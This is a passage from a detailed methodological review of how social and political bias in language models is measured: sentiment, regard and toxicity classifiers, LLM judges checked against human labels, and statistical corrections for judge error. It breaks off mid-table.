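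### From sentiment to regard

*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measures how the sentiment of a model's text changes when one word in the prompt changes. GPT-2 wrote 1,000 continuations of "My friend is a baker, and we" and 1,000 of the same opening with "an accountant". Google's sentiment service scored the baker texts as more positive. At every possible cut-off for calling a text positive, the researchers took the difference between the shares of baker and accountant texts that counted as positive, then averaged these differences. This average, known as the Wasserstein-1 distance, was 0.13, or 13 percentage points.

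They suspected that the classifier might itself be biased about accountants, so in their main experiments they also scored the texts with a version of BERT trained on film reviews and with a word list. The word-list score was the number of positive opinion words divided by the number of all opinion words. It was less accurate than BERT on a standard test (69.6% against 92.7%), but the list contained no occupations, countries or names that could affect the score directly. On 100 generated sentences, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.75 for Google's classifier, 0.79 for BERT and 0.67 for the word list.

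Huang and colleagues then trained language models to write about different occupations with similar sentiment. Google's labels had guided some of this training, so a smaller gap on Google's scores alone could have meant only that the models had learned to write sentences that Google's classifier scored similarly. But the gap also shrank on the other two tools' scores. When people rated the sentences, the distance between designers and accountants fell from 0.333 to 0.056 for one of the trained models. The result held across classifiers, probably because the effect was so large.

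Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, argued that sentiment was the wrong thing to measure and introduced regard as an alternative. In their examples, where XYZ stands for a member of any group, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard, while "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard. Two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, so checking one tool against the other would have revealed no problem.

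Three people labelled each of 360 generated sentences for both sentiment and regard, and the researchers kept the 302 with a clear majority label. How closely the two agreed depended on the subject:

| Correlation | Sentences about respect | Sentences about occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment labels with human regard labels | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER with human sentiment labels | 0.78 | 0.71 |
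| VADER with human regard labels | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Sentences about respect tend to contain adjectives that express the judgement openly, while a job title can lower someone's standing without any negative words. Sheng and colleagues also trained a BERT classifier to label regard. It labelled just under 80% of the test sentences correctly, but with only 30 sentences, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

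*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) did this kind of testing on a much larger scale, with 23,679 prompts taken from the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about professions, genders, races, religions and political ideologies. The gender prompts are about American actors and actresses. Before scoring, the researchers replaced each person's name with "Person" so that the classifier could not react to the name.

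VADER and a regard classifier scored the same texts, which came from five versions of language models and the original Wikipedia sentences. The regard classifier gave men a larger share of positive labels than women in all six sources. Across the sources combined, VADER gave women a slightly larger share, 17.8% against 17.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. VADER also labelled 6.9% of the texts about men as negative, against 4.7% of those about women. The regard classifier likewise gave men a larger share of negative labels in five of the sources, but for GPT-2 it labelled 33% of the texts about women as negative and 28% of those about men. A researcher could therefore report that GPT-2 treats women worse, or that language models treat men worse, depending on the measure.

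Those small shares of negative texts are also less reliable than they look. On 1,960 texts labelled by people, VADER matched the human label for 81%, mainly because most of the texts were neutral. People agreed with only 46% of its "negative" labels, and it missed nearly half of the texts they considered negative.

### GPT-3 scored by five tools

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, tested directly how far such results depend on the researcher's choices. They divided the average score of texts from female prompts by the average for male prompts. A ratio above 1 means that the texts about women were more positive, or more toxic, depending on the measure. These are the results for GPT-3 when it added ten tokens (words or parts of words) to each prompt:

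| Measure and tool | BOLD prompts | Simple templates, such as "The woman is the most" |
|---|---|---|
| Regard | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment, VADER | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Toxicity, Detoxify | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| Toxicity, Perspective | 0.85 | 1.30 |

On the BOLD prompts, Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored the texts about women as 83% more toxic than those about men, while Perspective, Google's toxicity service, scored them as 15% less toxic. Chance in sampling is unlikely to explain this disagreement, because Akyürek and colleagues found it again with three other combinations of length and randomness. Across all four, the ratio of women's to men's toxicity scores stayed between 1.60 and 1.83 with Detoxify and between 0.83 and 0.85 with Perspective. On the templates, both tools scored the texts about women as more toxic every time.

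The sentiment comparison is less well supported. The paper describes the second sentiment tool as a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained for sentiment on SQuAD. But SQuAD is a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages and has no sentiment labels. The paper's footnote links to a question-answering model, which marks where in a passage an answer begins and ends. Loading it as a sentiment classifier would give it a final layer with random weights, so its scores would be meaningless.

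The footnote may contain the wrong link. An untrained final layer tends to give every text a similar score, which fits the ratio of 0.98 but not the 1.39 on the templates. The paper doesn't settle which model produced the numbers, but the released code should. Until that is clear, the contrast between 1.25 and 0.98 should carry little weight, though the toxicity contrast is unaffected.

Ratios can also make small differences look large. If women's texts average 0.10 and men's average 0.08, the ratio is 1.25, although the difference is only 0.02. If another tool gives averages of 0.50 for women and 0.51 for men, the ratio is 0.98 and the difference is 0.01. The problem is worst for toxicity because toxicity is rare. In GPT-2's texts about religions, the toxicity ratio of Sikhism to Hinduism was 18 when the model generated ten new tokens and 3.8 when it generated forty. BOLD has only 12 prompts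 about Hinduism, so a few texts could change the ratio greatly.

Two other features of the study may explain some of the disagreement. Akyürek and colleagues scored each prompt together with its continuation, and they don't mention replacing names, which Dhamala and colleagues had done. The scores could therefore reflect the actresses' names or the Wikipedia text about them, as well as what GPT-3 wrote. The toxicity scores also don't account for who is being insulted. In one GPT-2 text a bride is raped, and the text's Detoxify score of 0.98 counts towards the toxicity of texts about women.

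### Bias in the classifiers

Researchers can test whether a classifier scores groups differently by giving it pairs of sentences that differ only in a name or group word, such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "my dad". These sentences don't express any language model's preferences, so if the scores differ consistently over many pairs, the difference comes from the classifier.

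Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built 8,640 such sentences and used them in a competition where fifty teams submitted 219 systems for scoring sentiment or the strength of an emotion in tweets. The teams ran their systems on the sentences without knowing what the sentences were for.

Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the systems gave consistently higher scores to sentences about one gender. Consistent differences by race were even more common. Of the 36 systems that scored sentiment, 29 rated sentences with European American names as more positive, 4 rated those with African American names as more positive, and 3 showed no significant difference. The average differences were small, at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changing a single word moved one system's score by 0.34.

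Choosing an accurate classifier did not avoid the problem. Most systems without a significant gender difference did poorly on real tweets. On the emotion tasks, changing the gender moved these systems' scores by about 0.04, more than it moved the scores of systems with a significant bias, but the changes went in both directions and cancelled out. Among the sentiment systems that favoured women, the average advantage on pairs where the woman scored higher was 0.023 across all sentences and 0.039 across those with no emotion words. If newer tools behave the same way, a name can affect the score most in restrained prose like a modern assistant's.

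*Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) later adapted the sentences to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German and tested classifiers trained on Amazon reviews. It found the same kind of bias in all four languages, generally more than in English, and often against men. Some of the worst errors did not show up in the averages. When the person in a German sentence changed from an unmarked "him" to a member of an immigrant group, a simple word-based classifier often changed its rating from "very positive" to "very negative". Classifiers built on pretrained networks such as BERT made smaller and more varied errors.

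Many developers save money by training one classifier on English reviews and using it in other languages. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, found that this usually increased bias, especially racial bias. They also found that copies of a classifier trained from different random starting points could be equally accurate on reviews but differ substantially in bias. A classifier's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it treats different groups. If a language model's answers about immigrants score lower in Japanese than in English, the classifier may be causing the difference.

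### How classifier bias passes for a model's preference

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model writes warmer reference letters for people called Adam than for people called Jamel. The model in fact treats both names the same, and the letters differ only by random variation. But the classifier used to score the letters scores a text 0.01 lower when it contains the name Jamel, so letters for Adam average 0.60 and letters for Jamel average 0.59.

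If the scores of individual letters have a standard deviation of 0.2, a study with 100 letters per name will probably miss this difference. The standard error of the difference is 0.2 × √(2/100), or about 0.028, nearly three times the difference. With 10,000 letters per name, the standard error falls to 0.0028 and the difference becomes highly significant. The researcher would then report that the model prefers Adam, although the entire effect comes from the classifier.

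Using several classifiers helps only if their biases differ. A majority vote of the 36 sentiment systems in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study would still have favoured European American names, because 29 of them did.

### Evidence that the tools agree

Some recent studies are more encouraging. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) scored 22 language models on how much the sentiment of their text changes with a person's pronouns. The analysis used RoBERTa, a neural network related to BERT, and was repeated with VADER. The two sets of model scores correlated at 0.785. With 22 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.91, so the classifiers do agree, but the agreement might be only moderate.

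Each model continued 200 sentences in 11 versions, with "he", "she", "they" and newer pronouns such as "xe". For each sentence, the researchers measured how far the 11 sentiment scores lay from their average, then averaged these distances and subtracted the result from 1. The final number measures only how similar the sentiment is across pronouns, so the two tools could agree on it while disagreeing about which pronoun gets the most positive text.

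The models' output was also quite random, so 11 continuations with the same pronoun would have differed too. A model that writes blandly will vary little and get a high fairness score from either tool, regardless of how it handles pronouns. Some of the correlation probably reflects how emotional each model's writing is.

*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what ten Chinese models write in sentences beginning with "we" and "they". The researchers classified sentiment by a majority vote of three tools. In a sample of 200 sentences, the vote matched the labels agreed on by three of the researchers 83.5% of the time, which is good agreement for a task with three labels. The researchers call this comparison a reliability check and draw conclusions only about the direction of a difference.

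Their caution is justified, because many of the differences between "we" and "they" sentences were small, with odds ratios between 1.0 and 1.2. If 30% of the "they" sentences were positive, an odds ratio of 1.2 would mean that about 34% of the "we" sentences were. Errors that are equally common in both kinds of sentence would mostly shrink this difference. But if the tools mislabeled "we" sentences as positive a few percentage points more often than "they" sentences, those errors could create the whole difference. A check on 200 sentences can't rule this out, because even with 100 of each kind, the difference between the two error rates would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

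One of the three tools, DeepSeek-V3, also broke ties and was among the ten language models tested. Measuring toxicity instead of sentiment changed the conclusion. Models trained to follow instructions often showed smaller sentiment gaps, but their toxicity gaps were more persistent.

### Why agreement is not enough

Two tools can agree because both measure the right thing or because they share a flaw, and their correlation doesn't show which. Suppose that 20% of the variance in each tool's scores comes from the bias that researchers want to measure, 58.5% from a shared flaw, such as a reaction to emotional prose, and 21.5% from each tool's own noise. If these parts are independent, the tools correlate at 0.20 + 0.585 = 0.785, the same figure as in the GIFI study. Yet each tool correlates with the real bias at only √0.20, or about 0.45. These shares are invented, but the correlation alone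 doesn't rule them out.

Sentiment tools probably share flaws, because they often learn from similar reviews and tweets and all measure tone, not stance. Researchers can use language models to classify stance instead, but different models also give conflicting labels.

A stable ranking of models is weaker evidence still, because a ranking can survive errors that ruin a comparison between groups. In this invented example, the true gap is how much more favourably each model writes about women than men. Tool P adds 0.03 to every gap and tool Q subtracts 0.03:

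| | True gap | Gap with tool P | Gap with tool Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Model C | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Both tools rank the models in the correct order, and their scores correlate perfectly. But all three models favour women according to P, while two of the three favour men according to Q. As in the measurement formula, the classifier's bias cancels when models are compared with each other, but not when groups are compared within a model. Two tools' scores can therefore correlate highly even when the tools contradict each other in the way Akyürek and colleagues' study found.

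Even the ranking is reliable only if it takes the direction of the gap into account. If researchers rank the models by the size of the gap alone, model C is the most biased with tool P and model A with tool Q. In *VLBiasBench*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) use this method to rank models that interpret images, taking the difference between the highest and lowest average VADER score of any group. Because VADER rated most responses as positive, they used uneven cut-offs, counting a text as positive above 0.5 and negative below −0.3. They argue that these are fair for ranking models because every model faces the same ones. But the same cut-off can affect models differently. If one model's answers about two groups score 0.45 and 0.55, only the second counts as positive, while another model's 0.65 and 0.75 both do.

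### Testing the classifier on the model's own text

Researchers can reduce these problems by applying the paired-sentence test to the outputs they want to score. In the reference-letter study, they would copy each letter, swap in the other name, and score both versions. If the Adam letters average 0.60 and the same letters with Jamel's name average 0.59, the 0.01 difference comes from how the classifier scores the names. They can then give each letter the average score of its two versions. Any remaining gap between the letters written for Adam and those written for Jamel must come from the rest of the text.

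Replacing every name with "Person", as Dhamala and colleagues did, is simpler. But it removes information along with the bias, and political stance classifiers already perform poorly on texts that don't name their target. Indirect clues about the group may also remain.

Swapping works for people, and often for countries and religions, because a sentence about one usually makes sense about another. It works much less well for policies. An answer that recommends rent caps because rents are soaring makes no sense if "rent caps" becomes "school vouchers". For policy scores, researchers have to check the classifier against the judgments of people who have read the answers.

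## Language models as judges of stance, checked against people

Most recent studies of political stance in language models use an LLM judge. Researchers have to compare its labels with those of human readers before relying on them, and some have done this far more thoroughly than others.

### IssueBench

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied which side models take when users ask for help with writing. They collected 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from real conversations with chatbots. They phrased each issue neutrally, positively and negatively, as in "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Eight models then answered each prompt in a reduced set of 636,000 five times. This produced more than 25 million answers, so a judge had to label them.

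The judge gave each answer one of six labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only points in favour |
| 2 | Overwhelmingly in favour, with a small mention of the other side |
| 3 | Neutral or ambivalent |
| 4 | Overwhelmingly against, with a small mention of the other side |
| 5 | Only points against |
| Refusal | The model declines the request |

To choose a judge, two of the researchers first labelled 500 answers from a pilot study. They disagreed on 14 (2.8%), and a third researcher settled those. Both labellers helped write the paper and knew the scale well, so people less familiar with it would probably disagree more often.

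Röttger and colleagues then tried 13 language models as judges, each with 8 versions of the instructions, and compared their labels with the human ones using *macro F1*. This is the average of the F1 scores for the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.77, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored highest. In most of its errors it confused "only" with "overwhelmingly", and it almost never mistook support for opposition. When the team merged labels 1 and 2, and labels 4 and 5, its macro F1 rose to 0.88.

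The accuracy of 0.77 is probably a slight overestimate, because it is the best of 104 combinations and comes from the same 500 answers that the team used to choose the best one. With differently worded instructions, the same Llama model scored as low as 0.62, so a researcher who writes new instructions can't assume an accuracy of 0.77.

The figure is also an average over labels and models, so it doesn't show whether the judge is more accurate for some labels or models than for others. Only 56 of the 500 answers had the human label 4. If the judge recognised 70% of those, the margin of error on that 70% would be about 12 percentage points either way. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the eight models tested, so it may have been unusually accurate or unusually lenient when judging answers in its own style.

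Even the winning instructions contain a mistake, at least as the paper's appendix prints them. Under label 4, they describe a text that argues against the issue and ends with a brief point in its favour, then call this a core example of "2". Only a comparison with the human labels could show whether this mattered. Llama hardly ever confused the two sides, so the mistake must have rarely affected its labels.

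These doubts matter more for some findings than for others. To compare models with American voters, Röttger and colleagues subtracted the share of answers against an issue from the share in favour. The models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones on 17 of 20 issues, with average distances of about 0.3 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The judge's confusion of "only" with "overwhelmingly" can't affect this result, because the calculation merges those labels. It could affect the finding that GPT-4o-mini usually added an opposing point on 77 of the 212 issues when the prompt asked for a positive text, because that count depends on telling the two labels apart, which the judge did least well.

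The judge's labels were also very similar across the eight models. The models may differ somewhat more than the labels show, because random mistakes made at the same rate on every model's answers shrink the measured differences between models.

### The wording of the question

IssueBench's results also hint that a prompt's phrasing, and not only what the model favours, can push answers to one side. GPT-4o-mini wrote most positively on "neutral" phrasings such as "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", and was most often neutral on ones such as "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI". The first two name goals that few people would write an essay against, while "the ethics of" and "the societal impact of" invite a balanced discussion.

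Chalkidis measured how large this effect can be, using a panel of three judges from different developers: DeepSeek V4 Pro from China, Mistral Large 3 from France and Nemotron 3 Ultra from the United States. The final label was a majority vote, and none of the judges shared a developer with the tested models. The panel scored answers from −2 to +2, and the mean lean left out refusals. For climate change, a negative score means that the answer treats the problem as urgent. These are the averages for GPT-5.4 mini when the user took no side:

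| Request about climate change | Template prompts | Naturally worded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Information | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| The model's opinion | −1.03 | −0.30 |
| Help with writing | −1.56 | −0.06 |

The model appears to take strong stances when given template prompts but stays close to neutral when given natural ones. Across all six topics and three kinds of request, its average distance from neutral was 0.48 with templates and 0.07 without them. Climate change and the war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total difference. The templates for the war used the phrase "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which the model seems to have interpreted as already taking a side. When Chalkidis asked people to identify the user's stance, they also interpreted some of the template phrases as taking a side.

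People also rated the natural prompts about as likely as genuine chat messages to come from a real user, and the templates less likely. The smaller leans are therefore a better estimate of what users see, though a single model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the natural prompts and may not phrase things the way users do.

The judges agreed well. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.91 for answers to the templates and 0.82 for answers to the natural prompts. The more nuanced answers were harder to place on the scale. Agreement was lowest on Russia and Ukraine, where DeepSeek's labels differed most from the others. This is a reason to use judges from several countries, but Chalkidis compared the judges only with each other, not with human labels of the answers. The same panel scored both sets, so the gap between −1.63 and −0.39 is too large to be explained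 by small scoring errors, but it is less certain that −0.39 is itself accurate.

### OpenAI's evaluation

AI companies now use language models as judges to test their own products. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. On border policy, for example, one question is neutral, one leans mildly liberal, one leans mildly conservative, and two are emotionally charged, one from each side. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wants.

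The grader is GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. It looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The grader scores each kind separately and then gives the answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. All the models showed more bias on charged questions, especially liberal ones.

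These scores measure departures from a standard of objectivity, whichever side benefits. If a model echoed liberal and conservative users equally, it would get a high bias score, but its average lean would be near zero. OpenAI's result therefore can't show, and wasn't meant to show, whether a model favours the left or the right.

The scale also lacks a clear zero point. Even the reference answers score above zero, so 0.1 might mean mild bias or a good answer under a strict grader. OpenAI used the reference answers to check the grader while refining its instructions, but doesn't report how often the grader agreed with people. The GPT-5 models scored best on a test graded by a GPT-5 model, which may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing. A comparison with human labels would therefore have been particularly useful.

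OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses concern recipes, code and other nonpolitical matters. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The low figure shows that the grader rarely flags unbiased responses, but a grader that missed most subtle bias would also produce it.

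### Anthropic's evaluation

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics in 9 kinds of task. Each pair makes the same request from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for a Democratic health policy and one for a Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades both answers for even-handedness, with separate scores for refusals and for acknowledging opposing views.

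According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation published with the code, the grader can choose "A is better", "B is better" or "similarly helpful". A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5, and a model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

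With 1,350 pairs, a score of 95% has a margin of error of at least 1.2 points, so the top four are practically tied. The setups also differed. Claude ran with a *system prompt* (standing instructions from the developer) telling it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

A high score means that the model helps both sides equally well when they ask. A model can score high and still lean clearly to one side when it answers neutral questions, so the score is weak evidence of which policies the model favours. It is a sensible measure for a company that wants users of all parties to get equal service.

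To check its grader, Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 regrade a subsample of 250 prompts. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on even-handedness for 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 for 92%. Human graders reached 85% agreement in a similar exercise, and Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people. But the company does not report how often Claude's verdicts matched the human ones.

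Some of the 92% agreement would also be expected by chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.55, which is the value Anthropic reports for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Kappa for the two Claude models was 0.76. The overall even-handedness scores that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the models correlated at 0.86, but with only six models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.98.

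The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic read the disputed cases and found two kinds of pairs that GPT-5 sometimes passed and Claude failed. In the first, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, for example by saying only that the issue is complex and that people see it differently. In the second, both answers were helpful but one was better argued.

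Claude's grades seem closer to the published criterion, since an essay and a polite evasion are not similarly helpful. Part of the disagreement may be technical, because GPT-5's token probabilities were unavailable and Anthropic couldn't set exactly the same threshold for both graders. Either way, how far Llama 4 trails depends a good deal on which grader scores its answers. The disagreement also shows why graders need testing on bland answers in particular, since a grader that treats a neutral tone as fairness will reward a model for avoiding one side's requests.

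Newer Claude models have stayed at about the same level. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as similar to earlier models on bias and integrity tests, and in July it described Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8. The test can still detect a model that gets much worse, but it can hardly rank the good ones because their scores are so close to 100%.

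### A second judge, hidden names and different instructions

*Poli-Bias* includes some of the most thorough checks on a judge. It gives seven open-weight models pairs of invented conflict scenarios that differ only in which country attacks the other. Claude Opus 4.5 then scores the differences between the two answers in wording, severity, argument, legal standards and blame, each from 0 to 3, for a total out of 15. It judges every pair in both orders, in case it favours the first answer.

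Even a fair model's two answers will differ somewhat, so the totals mean little on their own. The researchers compared pairs of countries in conflict or tension against control pairs, which were either fictional countries or real ones with no recent quarrel. All seven models treated the pairs in conflict or tension less evenly than the control pairs, with gaps ranging from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

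A second judge, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, then rescored all the pairs. Its scores for the countries in conflict or tension were 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude's, a large difference given that Claude's averages ranged from 2.87 to 4.96. The two judges' rankings of the seven models correlated at 0.93, with two pairs of neighbours swapped. Their scores also led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. GLM-4.7 was harsher overall, but much of that harshness cancelled out when the researchers compared models or conditions. A single model's score, read as an absolute amount of bias, would differ greatly between the two judges.

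The researchers also hid the country names in some of the pairs and had the judges score them again, to test whether the judges were reacting to the countries themselves. Claude's scores hardly changed, agreeing with its original scores at 0.97, compared with 0.99 when it rescored the unmasked text. Hiding the names lowered the scores for countries in conflict or tension by 0.20 points more than those for fictional countries. This shift is small compared with Qwen's gap of 2.11, but if it is similar for every model, it is large enough to matter for Gemma's gap of 0.50.

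Finally, two people scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75, while Claude agreed with them at 0.50 and GLM-4.7 at 0.33. Half of the pairs were chosen to be difficult. On the other half, a random sample, Claude reached 0.69 and GLM-4.7 0.66, compared with 0.81 between the two people. So the judges are reasonably good on typical answers and much worse on difficult ones. These figures support the paper's recommendation to use the scores to compare models and conditions, not to judge individual pairs.

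Changing the judge's instructions can have a larger effect than changing the judge. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, studied how models explain social conflicts, such as why colleagues keep interrupting someone in meetings. One explanation might blame office culture and another the employee's manner, without either being rude. Han presented each situation in three ways: with named groups, with the names replaced by a description of each person's social position, and with explicit evidence for or against a particular explanation. Three scoring methods then measured how differently GPT-5.1 explained the two sides:

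| Scoring method | Named groups | Social positions | Explicit evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older single score | 0.938 | 0.531 | 0.578 |
| Detailed rubric on blame, framing and stance | 0.656 | 0.938 | 0.984 |
| Direct comparison of the two answers | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.516 |

All three rows describe the same answers, but naming the groups produces the most unequal explanations according to the older method and the least unequal according to the other two. Depending on the method, a researcher could conclude that the model reacts strongly to group labels or that it reacts mainly to circumstances.

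Han argues that a general instruction leaves the judge to decide what counts as unfair, while a detailed rubric limits it to the features the researcher listed. More detail therefore makes a judge easier to check but doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing. A second reader reviewed 20 cases chosen for closer study. They broadly supported the original reading in 8 cases, and in 6 the two readers disagreed or set the boundary differently. In the other 6, scoring each answer separately could not capture the main pattern, such as the model withdrawing from both sides. The cases were not a random sample, so these numbers don't estimate how often judges fail.

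### Ordinary readers as the standard

So far, the human standard has been a few researchers or trained readers applying written rules. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study that used the public instead. Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats and Republicans both saw a left slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. People rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, followed by xAI's, while the ratings for Google's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

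This is direct evidence of how people perceive the products, and it is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint because opposing parties agree. The researchers told Fox Business that they were measuring how users perceive the models' default slant, not the companies' motives.

But perceived slant differs from stance because it depends on a reader's idea of what the left and the right believe. If Republicans took up rent caps next year, an answer supporting rent caps would seem less left-leaning, though its stance would be the same. A reader may also detect slant in an answer that takes no position, because of the facts it includes or the words it uses for immigrants. And an answer can take a firm stance without seeming slanted when the question doesn't divide the parties, such as whether to protect an old railway station.

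Taking a position and presenting only one side's arguments often go together. One model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the death penalty should be abolished because human life is always valuable. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers rated the answer as left-leaning. A stance judge would surely label it as opposed to the death penalty. Since the position and the choice of arguments both lean left, we can't tell from the rating which one readers noticed.

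When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and readers saw less slant. The models may have dropped their recommendations or only softened the language around them. Hall also points out that perceived neutrality and accuracy don't always go together. Perceived slant may be the right measure for a company that wants the public's trust, but a researcher who wants to know which policies a model supports needs to ask readers a narrower question about a named target.

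In 2025 Hall said that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. Today's much stronger judges may do better, but a judge validated against expert stance labels would still need a separate check before researchers could use it to predict the public's perceptions.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Once researchers have chosen a human standard, they can use a labelled sample to estimate how often the judge errs and adjust its totals. Suppose that models A and B each take a side in half of their answers. A's wording is blunt, and the judge detects 95% of its stances. B's wording is softer, and the judge detects 70%. If the judge labels every stance it misses as neutral and never mistakes a neutral answer for a stance, it will report that A takes a side in 47.5% of its answers and B in 35%.

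The *sensitivity* of the judge is the share of stance-taking answers that it catches. Its *specificity* is the share of neutral answers that it correctly labels neutral. The share of answers that it reports as taking a side is made up of correct catches and false alarms:

**observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)**

Rearranging this gives the correction:

**true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

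In the example, specificity is 1, so the formula gives 0.475/0.95 = 0.50 for A and 0.35/0.70 = 0.50 for B. The formula also corrects for false alarms. If the judge mislabelled 4% of neutral answers as taking a side, B's measured rate would be 37%, and the corrected rate would be (0.37 + 0.96 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.33/0.66 = 0.50.

Researchers have to do this separately for each model. If they pooled the labelled answers of A and B, they would find an average sensitivity of 82.5%. Dividing both results by 0.825 would give 57.6% for A and 42.4% for B. The true gap is zero, but this "correction" widens the measured gap from 12.5 points to 15.2. A judge's overall accuracy, such as IssueBench's 0.77, also doesn't show whether the judge is more accurate on blunt models than on soft-spoken ones.

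Separate corrections need a lot of human labelling. Suppose people label 200 of B's answers and find that 100 take a side, of which the judge caught 70. The judge's estimated sensitivity is then 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points (61% to 79%). That alone would put B's true share anywhere between about 44% and 57%, even if everything else were known exactly. The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it divides by a number close to zero. If they add up to exactly 1, the judge is no better than guessing and no correction can help.

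In many studies, people check far fewer answers. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,117 answers from nine models. A small Llama model labelled the stances and Grok-3-mini checked the labels, although both were also among the nine models tested. People then checked a random sample of 60 labels and found 58 correct. This puts overall accuracy between about 89% and 99%, which is good, but the sample has only about six or seven answers per model, far too few to show whether the labels were less accurate for any one model.

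A judge's error rates may also differ between the two sides of an issue. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had language models label the slant of news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. The asymmetry may be different for chatbot answers, but even a milder one would create a false lean. If a judge identifies 90% of progressive answers and 60% of conservative ones, a model that gives 30% of each will appear to give 27% and 18%. To correct for this, researchers need enough human labels on both sides to estimate how often the judge mistakes each stance for each of the others.

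## Separating hedging and refusal from the direction of a view

The mean lean mixes two things: how often a model takes a side, and which side it then takes. Score each answer +1 if it supports a policy, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it is neutral. Then:

**mean lean = share of answers that take a side × average direction of those answers**

If *f* of *n* answers are in favour and *g* are against, the lean is (*f* − *g*)/*n*. The share that take a side is (*f* + *g*)/*n* and their average direction is (*f* − *g*)/(*f* + *g*), so the product is again (*f* − *g*)/*n*. Here are three invented models with 100 answers each:

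| | For | Against | Neutral | Share taking a side | Direction | Mean lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
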